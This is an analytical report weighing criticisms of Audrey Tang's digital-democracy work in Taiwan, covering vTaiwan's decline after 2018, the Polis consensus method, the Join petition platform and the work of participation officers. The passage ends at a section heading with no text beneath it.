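# Criticisms of Audrey Tang's digital democracy record in Taiwan

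## What did Audrey Tang do in Taiwan's government, and how was public consultation meant to work?

Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese software programmer, served in Taiwan's government from October 2016 to May 2024, first as a minister without portfolio and then as the first Minister of Digital Affairs. Abroad, Tang became known for digital democracy, the use of online tools to involve the public in policymaking between elections. Much of that reputation comes from vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic volunteers have run since 2014–15, mostly on rules for the digital economy.

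Critics in Taiwan and elsewhere say that vTaiwan faded after about 2018, that its results were not binding, that Tang's participation work had little to do with major policy, and that the digital ministry did too little against online fraud. These complaints concern different years, different offices and sometimes institutions that Tang never ran, so assessing each one requires knowing what powers Tang had at the time.

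### From the Sunflower protests to vTaiwan

In the spring of 2014, students and activists occupied government buildings in Taipei, including the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament. President Ma Ying-jeou's government was trying to rush through a trade agreement with China, and the protesters feared it would give Beijing too much leverage over Taiwan's economy. The occupation lasted more than three weeks and derailed the agreement. Tang helped build and maintain the protesters' internal communications network, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). Tang came from g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a volunteer civic technology community that helped lead what soon became known as the Sunflower Movement.

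Ma's government needed to win back some trust. Tang puts the president's approval rating that year at 9%. In a 2025 interview with the doctoral researcher Richard Haddock, on archive.tw, she recalled that the premier asked each cabinet minister to find a "reverse mentor" from civic tech. Jaclyn Tsai, a minister who handled rules for new technologies, invited Tang and one other g0v member into her office. (Jaclyn Tsai is a different person from Tsai Ing-wen, who became president in 2016.)

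In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai went to a g0v hackathon, a gathering where volunteers work on projects together, and asked for help creating a platform the whole nation could use for "rational discussion and deliberation of policy issues", according to Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021). The volunteers built vTaiwan. Its own page, *Where do we go as a society?* (2023), gives 2014 as the launch year, while MIT Technology Review gives 2015. Either way, vTaiwan began under Ma's party, the Kuomintang, well over a year before Tang held ministerial office. Tang then joined the cabinet of the rival Democratic Progressive Party as an independent.

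Accounts also differ on who owned vTaiwan. MIT Technology Review reported that g0v built it and still ran it in 2018. Tseng's doctoral thesis, *A comparative analysis of Decide Madrid and vTaiwan* (2020), counts it among the platforms that governments design and implement. Participedia describes a mixture in which g0v volunteers facilitated, the government-affiliated Science and Technology Law Institute put proposals into plain language, and the state provided funding. Participedia's account seems the most accurate. As minister, Tang could support vTaiwan, but it was never a department under her authority.

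### Two offices with very different powers

Tang joined the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, as a minister without portfolio on 1 October 2016. Ministers without portfolio work across ministries but head none of them. Tang said in the archive.tw interview that the post came with no budget, "not even travel funds in the early years", and that she remortgaged her house and paid for her own trips. The Executive Yuan set up the Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS) in 2016, according to PDIS's *Key networks for transparent participation*. About fifteen people worked there in 2017.

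Tang's formal powers were also modest. Under the Executive Yuan's *Directions for Implementing the Role of Participation Officers* (2017), one minister without portfolio, a role Tang filled, was to supervise "open government" work across the cabinet's agencies. That minister could build a network of contacts in the ministries and, when an official asked for it, call a meeting of several agencies on one issue. The directions did not give the minister the power to overrule a ministry. Tang told Haddock that one minister without portfolio could not direct all 32 ministries, each with its own culture.

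Tang's second office was head of the new Ministry of Digital Affairs, which opened on 27 August 2022. President Tsai Ing-wen had announced the plan for the ministry in May 2020, and the Legislative Yuan passed the bills in December 2021, according to the timeline in the ministry's *History*. The ministry took over work from the telecoms regulator, the economics and transport ministries, the National Development Council (the government's planning agency) and the cabinet's cyber security department, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. The law capped its staff at 598, according to OCAC News.

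Tang now had substantial funding. In 2023, Tang's only full calendar year as minister, the ministry had a budget of NT$13.6 billion and ended the year with 547 staff, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' performance report for the following year, *數位發展部 113年度施政績效報告*. About NT$8.1 billion of that budget was special funding for infrastructure. Tang valued this kind of funding because once parliament has approved a multi-year project, the next minister has to finish it, whereas projects run by a minister without portfolio often lapse when someone else takes over.

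The founding statute of the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2022) lists the ministry's tasks, which include drafting and carrying out digital laws, managing communications resources, supervising policy for digital industries and cyber security, and planning government digital services and open data. The ministry has two agencies, one for digital industries and one for cyber security. The list of tasks is mostly technical and does not include public consultation. It does not name fraud either, though anti-fraud work later became one of the ministry's main jobs.

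Tang left the ministry on 20 May 2024, when a new president took office. Huang Yen-nun became minister, and Lin Yi-jing replaced Huang on 1 September 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Ministers since 2022* (2025). Lin was still minister a year later, when Focus Taiwan published *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026). Since October 2024, Tang has been an ambassador-at-large, a post without a ministry.

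### The vTaiwan process, step by step

vTaiwan is a sequence of online and face-to-face steps, and the website is only one part of it. The aim is "rough consensus": a result that most participants can live with, short of unanimity. Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, in *vTaiwan*, a paper that Tang co-wrote, describe the goal as crafting national digital legislation in this way. The volunteers divide the process into four stages, which Participedia sets out in detail.

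Anyone could propose an issue at the volunteers' weekly Wednesday meeting, in person or online. To go further, the issue needed a vTaiwan facilitator willing to take it on and a government body willing to discuss it, so officials could stop a consultation before it began by declining to take part.

The next stage, gathering opinions online, took about a month. The organisers published background documents with a glossary, and sent out questionnaires that also asked who else should receive one. People could put questions to the government on a web forum and expect an answer within a week. They also voted on each other's statements in Polis, the software described below. The organisers then published the raw data and an analysis, and sent both to the agencies concerned.

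The organisers then held two preparatory meetings to decide whether the issue needed another month online. If it did not, they invited experts and the main affected groups to an in-person consultation. Its facilitator had already met the government side to agree on the scope. The organisers streamed the consultation live, and viewers could send in questions by chat.

In the last stage, participants and officials reviewed the results and looked for a rough consensus. The organisers turned it into a guideline or policy for an agency, or into a bill for parliament. The government was then supposed to accept the result or explain why it would not, so this was the other point at which officials could set a result aside. vTaiwan's consultations were never binding, because no law required the government to adopt their results. Even a result that the cabinet accepted could fail as a bill, as happened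 with online alcohol sales.

The public mostly did not write the text of the laws, although the term "crowdsourced laws" can suggest that it did. *vTaiwan 議題盤點* (2017), a working inventory of cases by g0v volunteers, notes that draft laws came mainly from the ministries that had proposed the topic. Some ministries hired scholars to write them, and others gave the job to the Science and Technology Law Institute.

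In an early case, Jaclyn Tsai asked whether Taiwanese start-ups could stop registering in the Cayman Islands, and the proposed remedy was a new, looser legal form for companies with few shareholders. According to Tang's slides on Speaker Deck, the first discussion was on 1 February 2015, the public consultation was on 12 March, a working group was formed on 17 March, and a draft act went to the legislature on 1 May, three months after the first discussion. According to the g0v inventory, the institute and a law professor supplied the draft text. The public's role was to comment on the problem and test the proposed solution.

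Under President Tsai, the government used vTaiwan only for digital-economy questions. Tang told MIT Technology Review that this was because the process suited "emergent" matters, where only a few early adopters have experience so far.

### How Polis finds agreement

Colin Megill and a few friends in Seattle created Polis after the Occupy Wall Street and Arab Spring protests of 2011. Users read short statements by other people, vote agree, disagree or pass on each, and can add their own. They can't reply to each other, and Tang reasoned that this takes away most of trolls' motivation. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. The software compares the rows, places people who vote alike close together on a map, and marks the clusters as opinion groups. The groups are based only on votes, so users don't choose a group or state their occupation.

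Polis then picks out the statements that win support across the groups, which can produce a very different ranking from a simple vote count. In an invented example, 1,000 people vote on rental scooters in a town split between people who hate them and people who ride them.

| Statement (invented) | Larger group, 700 people | Smaller group, 300 people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban rental scooters | 95% agree (665) | 5% agree (15) | 680 agree |
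| Allow parking only in marked bays | 65% agree (455) | 62% agree (186) | 641 agree |

The ban wins by headcount, 680 to 641. One simple way to reward support on both sides is to multiply the two groups' shares of agreement. The ban then scores 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, while the parking rule scores 0.65 × 0.62, or about 0.40. The parking rule wins easily, although the larger group likes it much less than the ban. Under this kind of scoring, 700 people cannot outvote 300 by numbers alone, so anyone who wants a statement to rank higher has to write one that the other side can accept.

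The dispute over the ban remained. vTaiwan's organisers reported the polarising statements alongside the shared ones and took both into the later meetings. The percentages also describe only the people who chose to take part. According to Participedia, which draws on a 2017 study by the British foundation Nesta, each of vTaiwan's Polis discussions had between 350 and 2,300 participants. Tseng argues that a user's influence on policy depended on how officials interpreted the output and on the legitimacy and resources that the government then gave it.

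### Join and the participation officers

The government also had its own participation website, Join, which the National Development Council ran and Tang oversaw as minister. It too predated Tang's time in office. In July 2014, according to OCF's *Howard's Slide Text in SoCP*, a national conference on trade and the economy called for a central site modelled on the White House's petition page. The cabinet issued the rules a year later. Tang described Join to MIT Technology Review as basically the vTaiwan process with senior career civil servants in place of g0v volunteers.

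Under the Executive Yuan's *Directions for Implementing Online Participation in Public Policy* (2015), in the April 2018 version, a petition that gathers 5,000 supporters within 60 days must receive an official answer. The responsible agency has two months, which it can extend by up to two more, and it must give reasons. It may accept the petition in full or in part, or dismiss it. Petitions cannot address relations with China, foreign affairs, defence, or any bill that the cabinet has already sent to parliament. The threshold is low for a country of 23 million. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, notes that a petition on Latvia's public platform needs 10,000 signatures.

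Participation officers connected the petitions to the ministries. They are civil servants who deal with the public as press officers deal with journalists, a comparison PDIS's *New PO reports for duty* also makes. The 2017 directions required every ministry to appoint at least one. The officers could bring petitioners, officials and affected groups together in a collaborative meeting to establish the facts of one issue and discuss workable solutions. Tang said in the archive.tw interview that they took up two cases a month for three years before the pandemic, one the officers chose by vote from the public's petitions and one ministers put forward.

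## Did vTaiwan fade after 2018, and did it matter that its results were not binding?

vTaiwan did fade, and the slowdown began about two years before the pandemic. The best evidence comes from the volunteers who run it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, listed the topics the community had taken up since 2015, with a year beside nearly all of them.

| Year | New topics on the volunteers' list |
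|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 |
| 2016 | 4 |
| 2017 | 7 |
| 2018 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1 (electric scooters) |
| 2020 | 1 (open parliament) |
| 2021 and 2022 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 (artificial intelligence) |

The list has only 24 entries up to the end of 2017, even including one undated topic, remote education, while the volunteers counted 26 cases by early 2018. Two missing cases would not change the pattern much. vTaiwan was busiest in 2015, before Tang became a minister. It had seven topics in 2017, Tang's first full year in office, and the number dropped in 2018.

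### What the early figures measured

There had been 26 vTaiwan cases by the end of February 2018, and 80% of them (about 21) had led to "some decisive government action", according to g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*. MIT Technology Review found the same figures on vTaiwan's website that August.

How impressive vTaiwan's record is depends on what counts as action. In January 2020 Beth Noveck, who directed the Governance Lab at New York University, and Dane Gambrell asked Tang whether "26 pieces of legislation", a figure they regularly cited, was still correct. According to the transcript on archive.tw, Tang replied that a few cases had moved from draft to law but that the number of cases had not changed. So some of the 26 had at first produced only drafts. In the cyberbullying case, participants decided that Taiwan didn't need a new law, which may well have been right but doesn't count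 as legislation.

The only case under way at the time concerned electric scooters. Taipei, which has bike lanes, wanted to class them as electric bicycles, while places without bike lanes leaned towards treating them as ordinary scooters. Tang said that the parties had reached an agreement but that it had not yet led to a regulation.

Later accounts made the record sound stronger. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of Tang's co-written book *Plurality*, gives a figure of 28 issues and says 80% led to "legislative action", a stricter standard than the volunteers' wording implied. The volunteers' wording is safer, but their 80% success rate still covers only favourable cases, because a consultation could start only if a government body had agreed to discuss the issue.

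Sources disagree about what the figure of 200,000 vTaiwan participants measures. MIT Technology Review wrote in 2018 that 200,000 people had taken part in a vTaiwan discussion, and *Plurality* says vTaiwan had about 200,000 users at its peak, roughly 1% of the population. But People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, which draws on interviews with current volunteers, gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list by 2020.

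The figure of 200,000 seems more likely to have come from the mailing list. If all 26 cases had each drawn 2,300 people, the top of Participedia's range for a Polis discussion, and nobody had joined twice, the total would still be just under 60,000. The Uber case drew more than 4,000, which hardly changes the total. Questionnaires, the web forum and livestreams reached other people, so 200,000 could be a fair estimate of vTaiwan's audience, but it is probably much too high for the number who voted or commented.

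### Online alcohol sales and Uber

The two cases that vTaiwan's admirers cite most often turned out very differently.

Around 2011, Taiwan's finance ministry decided to legalise online alcohol sales. It then spent about four years in fruitless talks with alcohol merchants, e-commerce platforms and social groups, which worried that children could easily buy liquor. In early March 2016 the question went to vTaiwan, where about 450 people proposed solutions and voted on them. Within weeks they had recommended that only a handful of platforms and distributors sell alcohol online, and that buyers pay by credit card and collect their purchases at a convenience store. By late April the government had put these ideas into a draft bill and sent it to parliament, MIT Technology Review reported.

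Tsai Ing-wen's new government took office that May and withdrew every bill still awaiting approval, including the alcohol bill. Observers thought Tsai wanted to set her agenda apart from her predecessor's.

Ma's cabinet had done what the participants asked, although critics treat the bill's failure as proof that the government could ignore vTaiwan. A law obliging the cabinet to adopt vTaiwan's results would have made no difference in April 2016. To save the bill, the law would have had to bind the next government as well. A better complaint is that Tsai's government could have reintroduced a compromise the opposing sides had already reached. Tang, who joined the cabinet that October, could not have ordered the finance ministry to do so.

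The more famous case is Uber, which entered Taiwan in 2013 and met fierce opposition from taxi drivers. In 2015 the ministries of transport, economic affairs and finance asked vTaiwan to take up the issue, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* reports that more than 4,500 people voted on 145 statements in Polis. Two camps formed within days, with about twice as many people against Uber as in favour.

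To win votes from the other side, people began to write statements about passenger safety and liability insurance. Seven statements got almost universal approval. One was that the government should set up "a fair regulatory regime", another that private passenger vehicles should be registered, and another that a for-hire driver should be free to join several fleets and platforms. Tang, who was not yet a minister, took the seven into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts.

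Sources give less detail about what happened next. MIT Technology Review reported that the government adopted new regulations along the lines vTaiwan had produced. Bertelsmann Stiftung instead describes a draft bill and says that many of the proposals passed. Neither dates the new rules or traces any of them to one of the seven statements. In January 2024, on the podcast Your Undivided Attention, Tang said that Uber had been a legal taxi fleet for many years and that many of the older fleets now worked like Uber. Tang also said that everyone had been satisfied with terms that included insurance and a promise that surge pricing would never undercut the taxi meter.

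This fits the seven statements, but so would many other outcomes. Almost any set of rules could pass as "a fair regulatory regime". The consultation probably helped steer policy away from both banning Uber and leaving it unregulated. Showing that it produced Taiwan's Uber regulations would require a rule-by-rule comparison, which these accounts don't provide.

The Uber case shows that officials sometimes act on non-binding results. It helped that three ministries had asked for the consultation. Another vTaiwan case, on financial technology, led to an act that created a "sandbox" where companies can test new services on a small scale within Taiwan's otherwise tight financial rules.

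### What the critics said

Four Taiwanese critics spoke to MIT Technology Review in August 2018, and none opposed online consultation itself. Jason Hsu, a former activist who had helped create vTaiwan and was by then an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government did not have to heed it. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned that if the government ignored vTaiwan's recommendations, as it had with alcohol sales, people might see the process as "openwashing", or appearing open while public input changes nothing.

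Karen Yu, a legislator from Tsai's own party, said that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" for the government and had at times come "close to death". Her account is damaging because she had no partisan reason to criticize the project. Wu Min Hsuan, who had taken part in the Sunflower occupation of parliament, thought the experiment was valuable but said, "It needs real power."

Kao and Wu also objected that vTaiwan was limited to digital-economy questions. Both thought the government should have tried the process on pension reform, which far more people cared about, and Kao would have added labour reform. Making the results binding would not have widened the range of topics and might have narrowed it, since a ministry that must obey the outcome has more reason to keep its important decisions out of the process.

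In a later Daily Beast article, after he had left parliament, Hsu said vTaiwan "hasn't been used for any major decisions since 2018" and that legislators "don't take it seriously" because the government need not adopt its recommendations. Noveck quotes both remarks in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* and writes that the article confirmed what she had "long suspected and feared". In 2018 she had called Taiwan's experiment "a step in the right direction" and far more institutionalised than similar projects elsewhere. Her change of mind carries some weight because she had promoted vTaiwan as a model. Hsu had been an opposition politician, but the volunteers' own list supports the 2018 date.

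Noveck compares vTaiwan with Decide Madrid, the Spanish capital's participation website. Almost half a million people signed up there, and one of the 28,000 proposals that residents submitted from 2015 onwards became policy. The comparison shows that vTaiwan was not unusual in disappointing people, but it doesn't show which design worked better, because Madrid's total includes every idea residents submitted, whereas vTaiwan's 26 cases include only issues that officials had agreed to discuss.

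### The law that would have given vTaiwan more power

In 2018 it looked as if vTaiwan might soon get firmer legal support. A draft digital communications law was before parliament, and Tang told MIT Technology Review that it would send digital-economy issues to an open process "that the government has the duty to support". Nobody had settled what "support" meant. In another conversation on archive.tw, Tang said that the draft would give such processes constant state support without tying the law to vTaiwan. *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, an essay on the website of Tang's office, PDIS, said that the government's freedom to disregard vTaiwan's recommendations "may soon change".

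In a January 2020 interview on archive.tw, Tang said that a bill with a clause empowering citizen-led forums on issues that cut across ministries, and requiring the cabinet to respond to them, had failed to pass in the previous parliamentary session. Tang blamed a "very technical reason": the clause gave the job to the cabinet as a whole, but President Tsai had since promised a digital ministry or council, so the wording was out of date. Tang expected the law founding the new body to fill the gap, and thought all four parties in parliament supported this.

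The digital ministry's founding statute did not fill the gap, since it leaves out public consultation. *Online participation* (Li Vigni, 2026), a comparison of four platforms that draws on forty interviews, reports that no one took over as vTaiwan's contact inside the government after Tang moved to the ministry. Tang is not solely to blame for the statute's omission, because parliament makes the laws. Still, before serving as digital minister for 21 months, Tang had predicted that the new minister would put vTaiwan on a permanent footing.

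Tang used the word "binding" more loosely than the critics did. In 2020 she said that vTaiwan's process remained binding as long as a minister was willing to call the relevant officials together. She attended perhaps one vTaiwan meetup in ten, had handed over the root password on entering government, and saw her main job as getting the right officials to attend. The process therefore relied on a minister's personal support, which ends when the minister leaves office. Tang understood this risk, and told Noveck and Gambrell that "without binding power there really is nothing left" of such tools, which is close to what Hsu and Kao had been saying.

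Even so, there is a good argument against making vTaiwan's results legally binding. The participants chose themselves, and 450 people with an interest in alcohol sales have no mandate to legislate for 23 million. Tang said in the same interview that vTaiwan's designers did not want to compete with elected representatives for legitimacy. They meant the process to define a problem early, while officials still knew little about it, and left the final decision to parliament.

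The failed clause would have been a compromise that obliged the cabinet only to respond, but that might have been enough. Join's results are not binding either, but its successful petitions must receive a reasoned answer. In 2018, Wu already considered Join much more productive than vTaiwan, and Yu pointed to the legitimacy it gained from government management. Join also had other advantages, such as a wider range of subjects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the duty to reply. Still, it suggests that the lack of a guaranteed response hurt vTaiwan more than the lack of a binding result.

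### Tang's reply

In January 2024, a host of Your Undivided Attention asked Tang about Hsu's later criticism. Tang accepted much of Hsu's description and offered several explanations.

Tang first pointed to Join, which she said vTaiwan had inspired. vTaiwan's participants are self-selected, whereas a successful Join petition has at least 5,000 people behind it, so career civil servants regard Join as more legitimate. Join became much more popular in 2017 and 2018. vTaiwan relied on weekly face-to-face meetings to set its agenda, and when the pandemic came it "did not convene as much" for three years. Many of its core contributors were also busy with contact tracing and maps showing where masks were available.

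Tang said vTaiwan was now back, with a grant from OpenAI, and was moving into a "lab-like, research-like role" in which communities would write rules for themselves instead of asking legislators to pass laws. One example was deciding what material should go into AI models that reflect Taiwanese culture. Join and the participation officers had become established parts of government. During the Uber debate, civil servants "really had no idea how to run these things", but a generation of them had since trained on vTaiwan's methods.

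The pandemic explains vTaiwan's empty years of 2021 and 2022 quite well, but it can't explain 2018 and 2019. Tang's interview of January 2020 shows that the number of cases had already stalled while the volunteers were still meeting every Wednesday. They had turned to other projects, such as fact-checking the presidential candidates and arranging meetings between supporters of rival parties. Tang was also already calling vTaiwan the "research arm" of Join, so its role as a laboratory predates both the pandemic and the OpenAI grant.

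Join's rise fits the dates much better and is the strongest part of the reply, but it also supports much of Hsu's case. If civil servants preferred a process they ran themselves, vTaiwan lost its route into lawmaking, and a laboratory that no longer asks legislators for laws will rarely influence major decisions. Whether this is a failure depends on what Join and the participation officers achieved with the methods they took over.

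Plurality acknowledges more of vTaiwan's problems than the podcast does. The chapter dates the downturn to the start of the pandemic, which is too late, but it lists three weaknesses in the design: the heavy demands on volunteers, the lack of any mandate for the government to respond, and a "somewhat narrow focus". The critics had raised the last two in 2018.

Li Vigni attributes vTaiwan's loss of influence to the lack of a formal coordinator in government. That lack must have hurt vTaiwan after 2022, but like the pandemic, it doesn't explain the earlier decline well. By Li Vigni's own account, Tang coordinated vTaiwan from 2016 to 2022, and the number of new cases collapsed in the middle of that period.

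### vTaiwan since 2023

The OpenAI money paid for Recursive Public, which vTaiwan ran in 2023 with the British policy institute Chatham House. It was part of an OpenAI programme to gather public views on how AI should behave. According to mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024), the organisers asked what should be "top of the agenda" as people develop AI, and whether AI should follow specific principles on questions where human rights, local laws and cultures conflict. The project revived the vTaiwan community, but its questions were about how AI systems in general should behave, and no Taiwanese ministry was waiting for the answers.

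vTaiwan then returned to domestic issues on a small scale. People Powered describes a group of five to seven active contributors with no direct government support, who have held a series of "Social Issue Meetups" since 2024. Peter Cui, the programme coordinator, puts attendance at around 50 people per event. Most participants are between 20 and 40 and well educated. The volunteers also used Polis early in the Bluebird movement, the protests over the respective powers of parliament and the cabinet, as Tang recalled in the 2025 interview on archive.tw.

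The group's best claim to recent influence concerns AI law. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that vTaiwan and the Taiwan Network Information Center held a roundtable on AI regulation in December 2024 and gathered suggestions for Taiwan's proposed basic law on AI. The volunteers presented their findings to the National Human Rights Commission in March 2025. Cui, the coordinator, told People Powered that some of this feedback appeared in the commission's recommendations on the draft law. The evidence for this influence is Cui's own account, and the commission advises lawmakers rather than writing the law.

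vTaiwan also held an event on the 2024 anti-fraud act, five months after the act had become law. To get an official response to their concerns, the volunteers submitted a petition through Join, and it passed the threshold for a government answer. Cui says that some members of the ruling party have shown interest in the results, but that the group has no figures on how many policies its work has directly shaped. By May 2026 Li Vigni was describing vTaiwan as "now marginalised", with about half a dozen activists who still meet every week.

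## How much did Tang's participation work influence government policy?

Tang's main answer to vTaiwan's critics is that its methods moved into government, where civil servants use them through Join and the participation officers. Civil servants do use these methods. *The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025) describes officers who use Polis, livestream their collaborative meetings and publish transcripts, with help from g0v members. Shu Yang Lin co-founded PDIS, Tang's office, so the account comes partly from an insider. However, the use of these methods does not show that they influenced policy, because a ministry can run an excellent meeting without changing its policy afterward.

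### What a successful petition gets

Join guarantees a successful petition a reasoned reply, but not adoption or even a meeting. On the podcast Your Undivided Attention in January 2024, Tang agreed with a host who overstated this guarantee by saying that 5,000 people who want the same thing get a facilitated discussion.

Officials decided which petitions got a collaborative meeting, and petitioners had no vote. According to Berman and colleagues, officers from the National Development Council and staff from Tang's office, PDIS, drew up a shortlist before the participation officers' monthly vote.

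From 2015 to 2020, people filed 9,228 petitions, and 210 of them, about 2%, passed the threshold. The government held 80 collaborative meetings in that time, some on ministries' own topics, so most of the petitions that passed can't have had one. Each meeting lasted a day but took one to three months to prepare, because the officers first interviewed the petitioners and other affected groups, researched the issue and explained the process to everyone involved.

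The pace also seems to have slowed after the pandemic began. In January 2020 Tang told Noveck and Gambrell, in the interview on archive.tw, that the officers had handled 60 cases, roughly two a month. Four years later she spoke of more than 100 successful meetings, which implies a lower monthly rate unless "more than 100" was a large understatement.

Join's audience was much bigger than these numbers suggest. Tang put it at five million users as of about 2018, in a country of 23 million, and by January 2020 she was citing more than ten million visitors. But few people used it regularly. In the National Development Council's *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020), a survey of registered members, 82% had visited ten times or fewer and about a fifth had visited only once.

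### Plastic straws, tax returns and the time zone

In the summer of 2017, a petition to ban single-use utensils passed 5,000 signatures, and the participation officers voted to take it up. When officials contacted the petitioner, they found a 16-year-old who had written the petition for a civics assignment. The Environmental Protection Agency and the economics ministry invited activists, street-food sellers, homemakers and manufacturers to a collaborative meeting. The manufacturers said they had started making disposable utensils to protect public health when hepatitis B was widespread, and were now looking for new materials. The group spent the afternoon on ideas for replacing plastic straws.

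On 8 June 2018 the agency announced a draft rule. From July 2019, some 8,000 businesses and institutions could no longer give plastic straws to people eating in. Berman and colleagues say this removed an estimated 100 million straws a year. The petition led to a real change, though a much narrower one than the student had asked for. The change was also easy to make, because both agencies favoured a gradual ban and the manufacturers were not fighting it.

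Another 2017 petition called the online tax-filing system "explosively user-hostile". The finance ministry's participation officer took up the complaint, and users, designers, officials and contractors held workshops over four more months, where they built paper mock-ups. The new system opened just before the 2018 tax season. In a later poll, 77% of online filers said they finished within 20 minutes. Tang has said that the government responded when the complaint had about 50 supporters, which shows that a willing ministry could act quickly even when it had no duty to reply.

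Some campaigns did need the signatures. Taiwan allowed only certain imported menstrual cups to be sold, and only in physical shops. A group of businesswomen who wanted to open up the market gathered 6,100 supporters within two weeks, and the authorities approved their proposal in March 2017, Bertelsmann Stiftung reports.

Tang recalled that more than 8,000 people signed a larger petition to move Taiwan's clocks an hour ahead, to Japan's time zone, and that about 8,000 others signed a rival petition to keep the existing one. Taiwan has kept its time zone. Calling this openwashing would be unfair, because two groups of about the same size wanted opposite things and the government could not satisfy both.

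### How often petitions changed the rules

Tang has estimated that about half of the petitions that passed the threshold led to changes in regulations or laws. That would mean about 105 changes from the 210 petitions that passed it by 2020, but the estimate is undated and does not list the changes. Tang also argued that the rate could hardly be much higher because some controversial topics attract two opposing petitions. However, this would cap the rate at half only if nearly every petition had an opposing one.

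Outside researchers are less positive. *The "Propose" in the Join Platform* (Cheng, 2018), a master's thesis based on case records and interviews, found that the government did not adopt many of the successful petitions. It also found that extending the time for a reply helped change officials' minds. This partly supports Tang's argument that a duty to answer affects how officials behave, even when nobody can force them to agree.

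The most useful evidence comes from Terrence Chen's *When does digital democracy work?*, a study of 262 petitions that also draws on interviews with officials and citizens. Chen argues that success depended heavily on the policy area. Petitioners did better where new issues kept emerging, or where the main interest groups already shared an agenda with the government. They were unlikely to influence policy where the government was in conflict with social groups, or where experts dominated decisions.

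The plastic straw case fits this pattern well. Chen's finding also shows that even an accurate overall success rate would be a poor measure of influence, because it would count a better tax form and a new pension system as one change each.

### Pension and labour reform

In 2018, critics complained that consultation had avoided pension and labour reform. Chen's results suggest that moving vTaiwan's methods to Join did not resolve that complaint.

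In a 2022 case study for the European Democracy Hub, Ming-sho Ho defends consultation by arguing that people should limit what they expect from it. Ho writes that civic technology mostly helped to resolve disputes about the internet, and that "there is simply no technical solution" for conflicts over pensions, working hours, same-sex marriage and energy policy, which divided people by ideology and party.

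A consultation can be useful without ending a dispute, for example by showing which version of a pension cut people find least unfair, though Ho is right that no software would have reconciled people to smaller pensions. Tang's own criteria were also a reason to try. She told Haddock, in the 2025 interview on archive.tw, that these methods work best when an issue is urgent, unclear or both, and that labour and pension reform had helped to create such urgency in President Tsai's first years.

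However, Tang could not overrule a ministry, so the decision was not hers to make. Critics can fairly say that her participation work barely addressed the biggest disputes of the period, but they would need more evidence to say that she kept it away from those disputes.

People could still raise labour questions on Join through petitions. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that two petitions had each passed 5,000 signatures that year, one for a three-day weekend and the other for a working week of 30 to 35 hours, when the law allowed 40. The agencies had to answer by 26 June and 2 July, but the petitioners could not demand anything beyond an answer.

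### Who took part

Tang considers Join more legitimate than vTaiwan, but people who sign petitions select themselves too. In the National Development Council survey, 83% of members were aged 20 to 49 and 76% had been to university, both higher shares than among all Taiwanese internet users. Tang, by contrast, has said that students and retirees are especially active because they have more time. Both could be true, since the survey figures describe who the members are and Tang was describing how active they are, but neither group is a cross-section of the public.

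Organised groups also have an advantage. 林, 王 and 王 (2020), in *影響臺灣電子提案通過成案門檻之因素* (roughly, "factors affecting whether Taiwan's e-petitions pass the threshold"), analysed 504 petitions from 2016. Petitions backed by interest groups were more likely to succeed, while those that would spread costs widely were less likely to. Reaching 5,000 signatures may therefore reflect a group's ability to mobilise supporters as much as public demand.

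*A Study of Advocacy Groups' Motivation, Strategy, Self-Assessment to E-petitions*, a thesis on groups whose petitions passed in 2020–21, found that dissatisfaction with the government's answers led groups to question what the petitions were for. Join had attracted them partly because it was free and official and set a deadline for the government to answer. Bertelsmann Stiftung, by contrast, calls the authorities' responses generally "thorough and genuine". The petitioners' view deserves more weight on whether the replies dealt with their concerns, although people who lose a campaign are likely to be dissatisfied with the explanation.

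Tang's answer to self-selection is to invite people at random. On the January 2024 podcast, she said that the government texted thousands or tens of thousands of randomly chosen people from its official number, 111, and asked for their views. This improves on waiting for enthusiasts to find a website, because it reaches people who have never heard of vTaiwan and belong to no campaign group.

Inviting people by random text message only partly removes self-selection bias, because people still choose whether to respond. For the March 2024 deliberation on fraudulent advertisements, the government texted 200,000 numbers and about 450 people took part. Organisers can balance a group like this by age or region, but they can less easily balance it by willingness to spend a day discussing policy. Random texts also don't change who signs petitions on Join, so they can't make its earlier results more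 representative.

### Did the work depend on willing ministers?

Tang argues that trained civil servants outlast any one minister, and Join survived her departure. She told Haddock in 2025 that some recent petitions had drawn hundreds of thousands of signatures, whereas thousands had been a lot during her tenure. She also said every ministry had endorsed Taiwan's national plan for open government. vTaiwan never had such support across ministries.

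The participation work that survived had partly changed. Tang said that during the pandemic, participation officers did more communicating than deliberating, and worked on getting accurate information out before rumours spread. This was useful, but the public has less influence when civil servants explain a decision than when they bring people together before it is made. Li Vigni likewise describes Join as having strong institutional backing but "limited deliberative depth".

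Officials' goodwill had mattered from the start. Tang modeled the participation officers on Peggy Lo, an official who had joined the health ministry before Tang entered the cabinet. Lo handled the first citizens' petition on Join, which sped up national health insurance coverage of an expensive cancer drug. Tang wanted to support people like Lo in every ministry. Training could spread Lo's skills to other officials, but ministers could still choose not to use them.

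Tang has named two measures of success: whether civil servants feel safe enough to repeat the exercise, and how quickly participants see a measurable result. These are sensible tests of whether a programme will last. They also favour small problems with quick solutions, and neither measures how important the resulting change is.

### Robbins's critique and the electronic identity card

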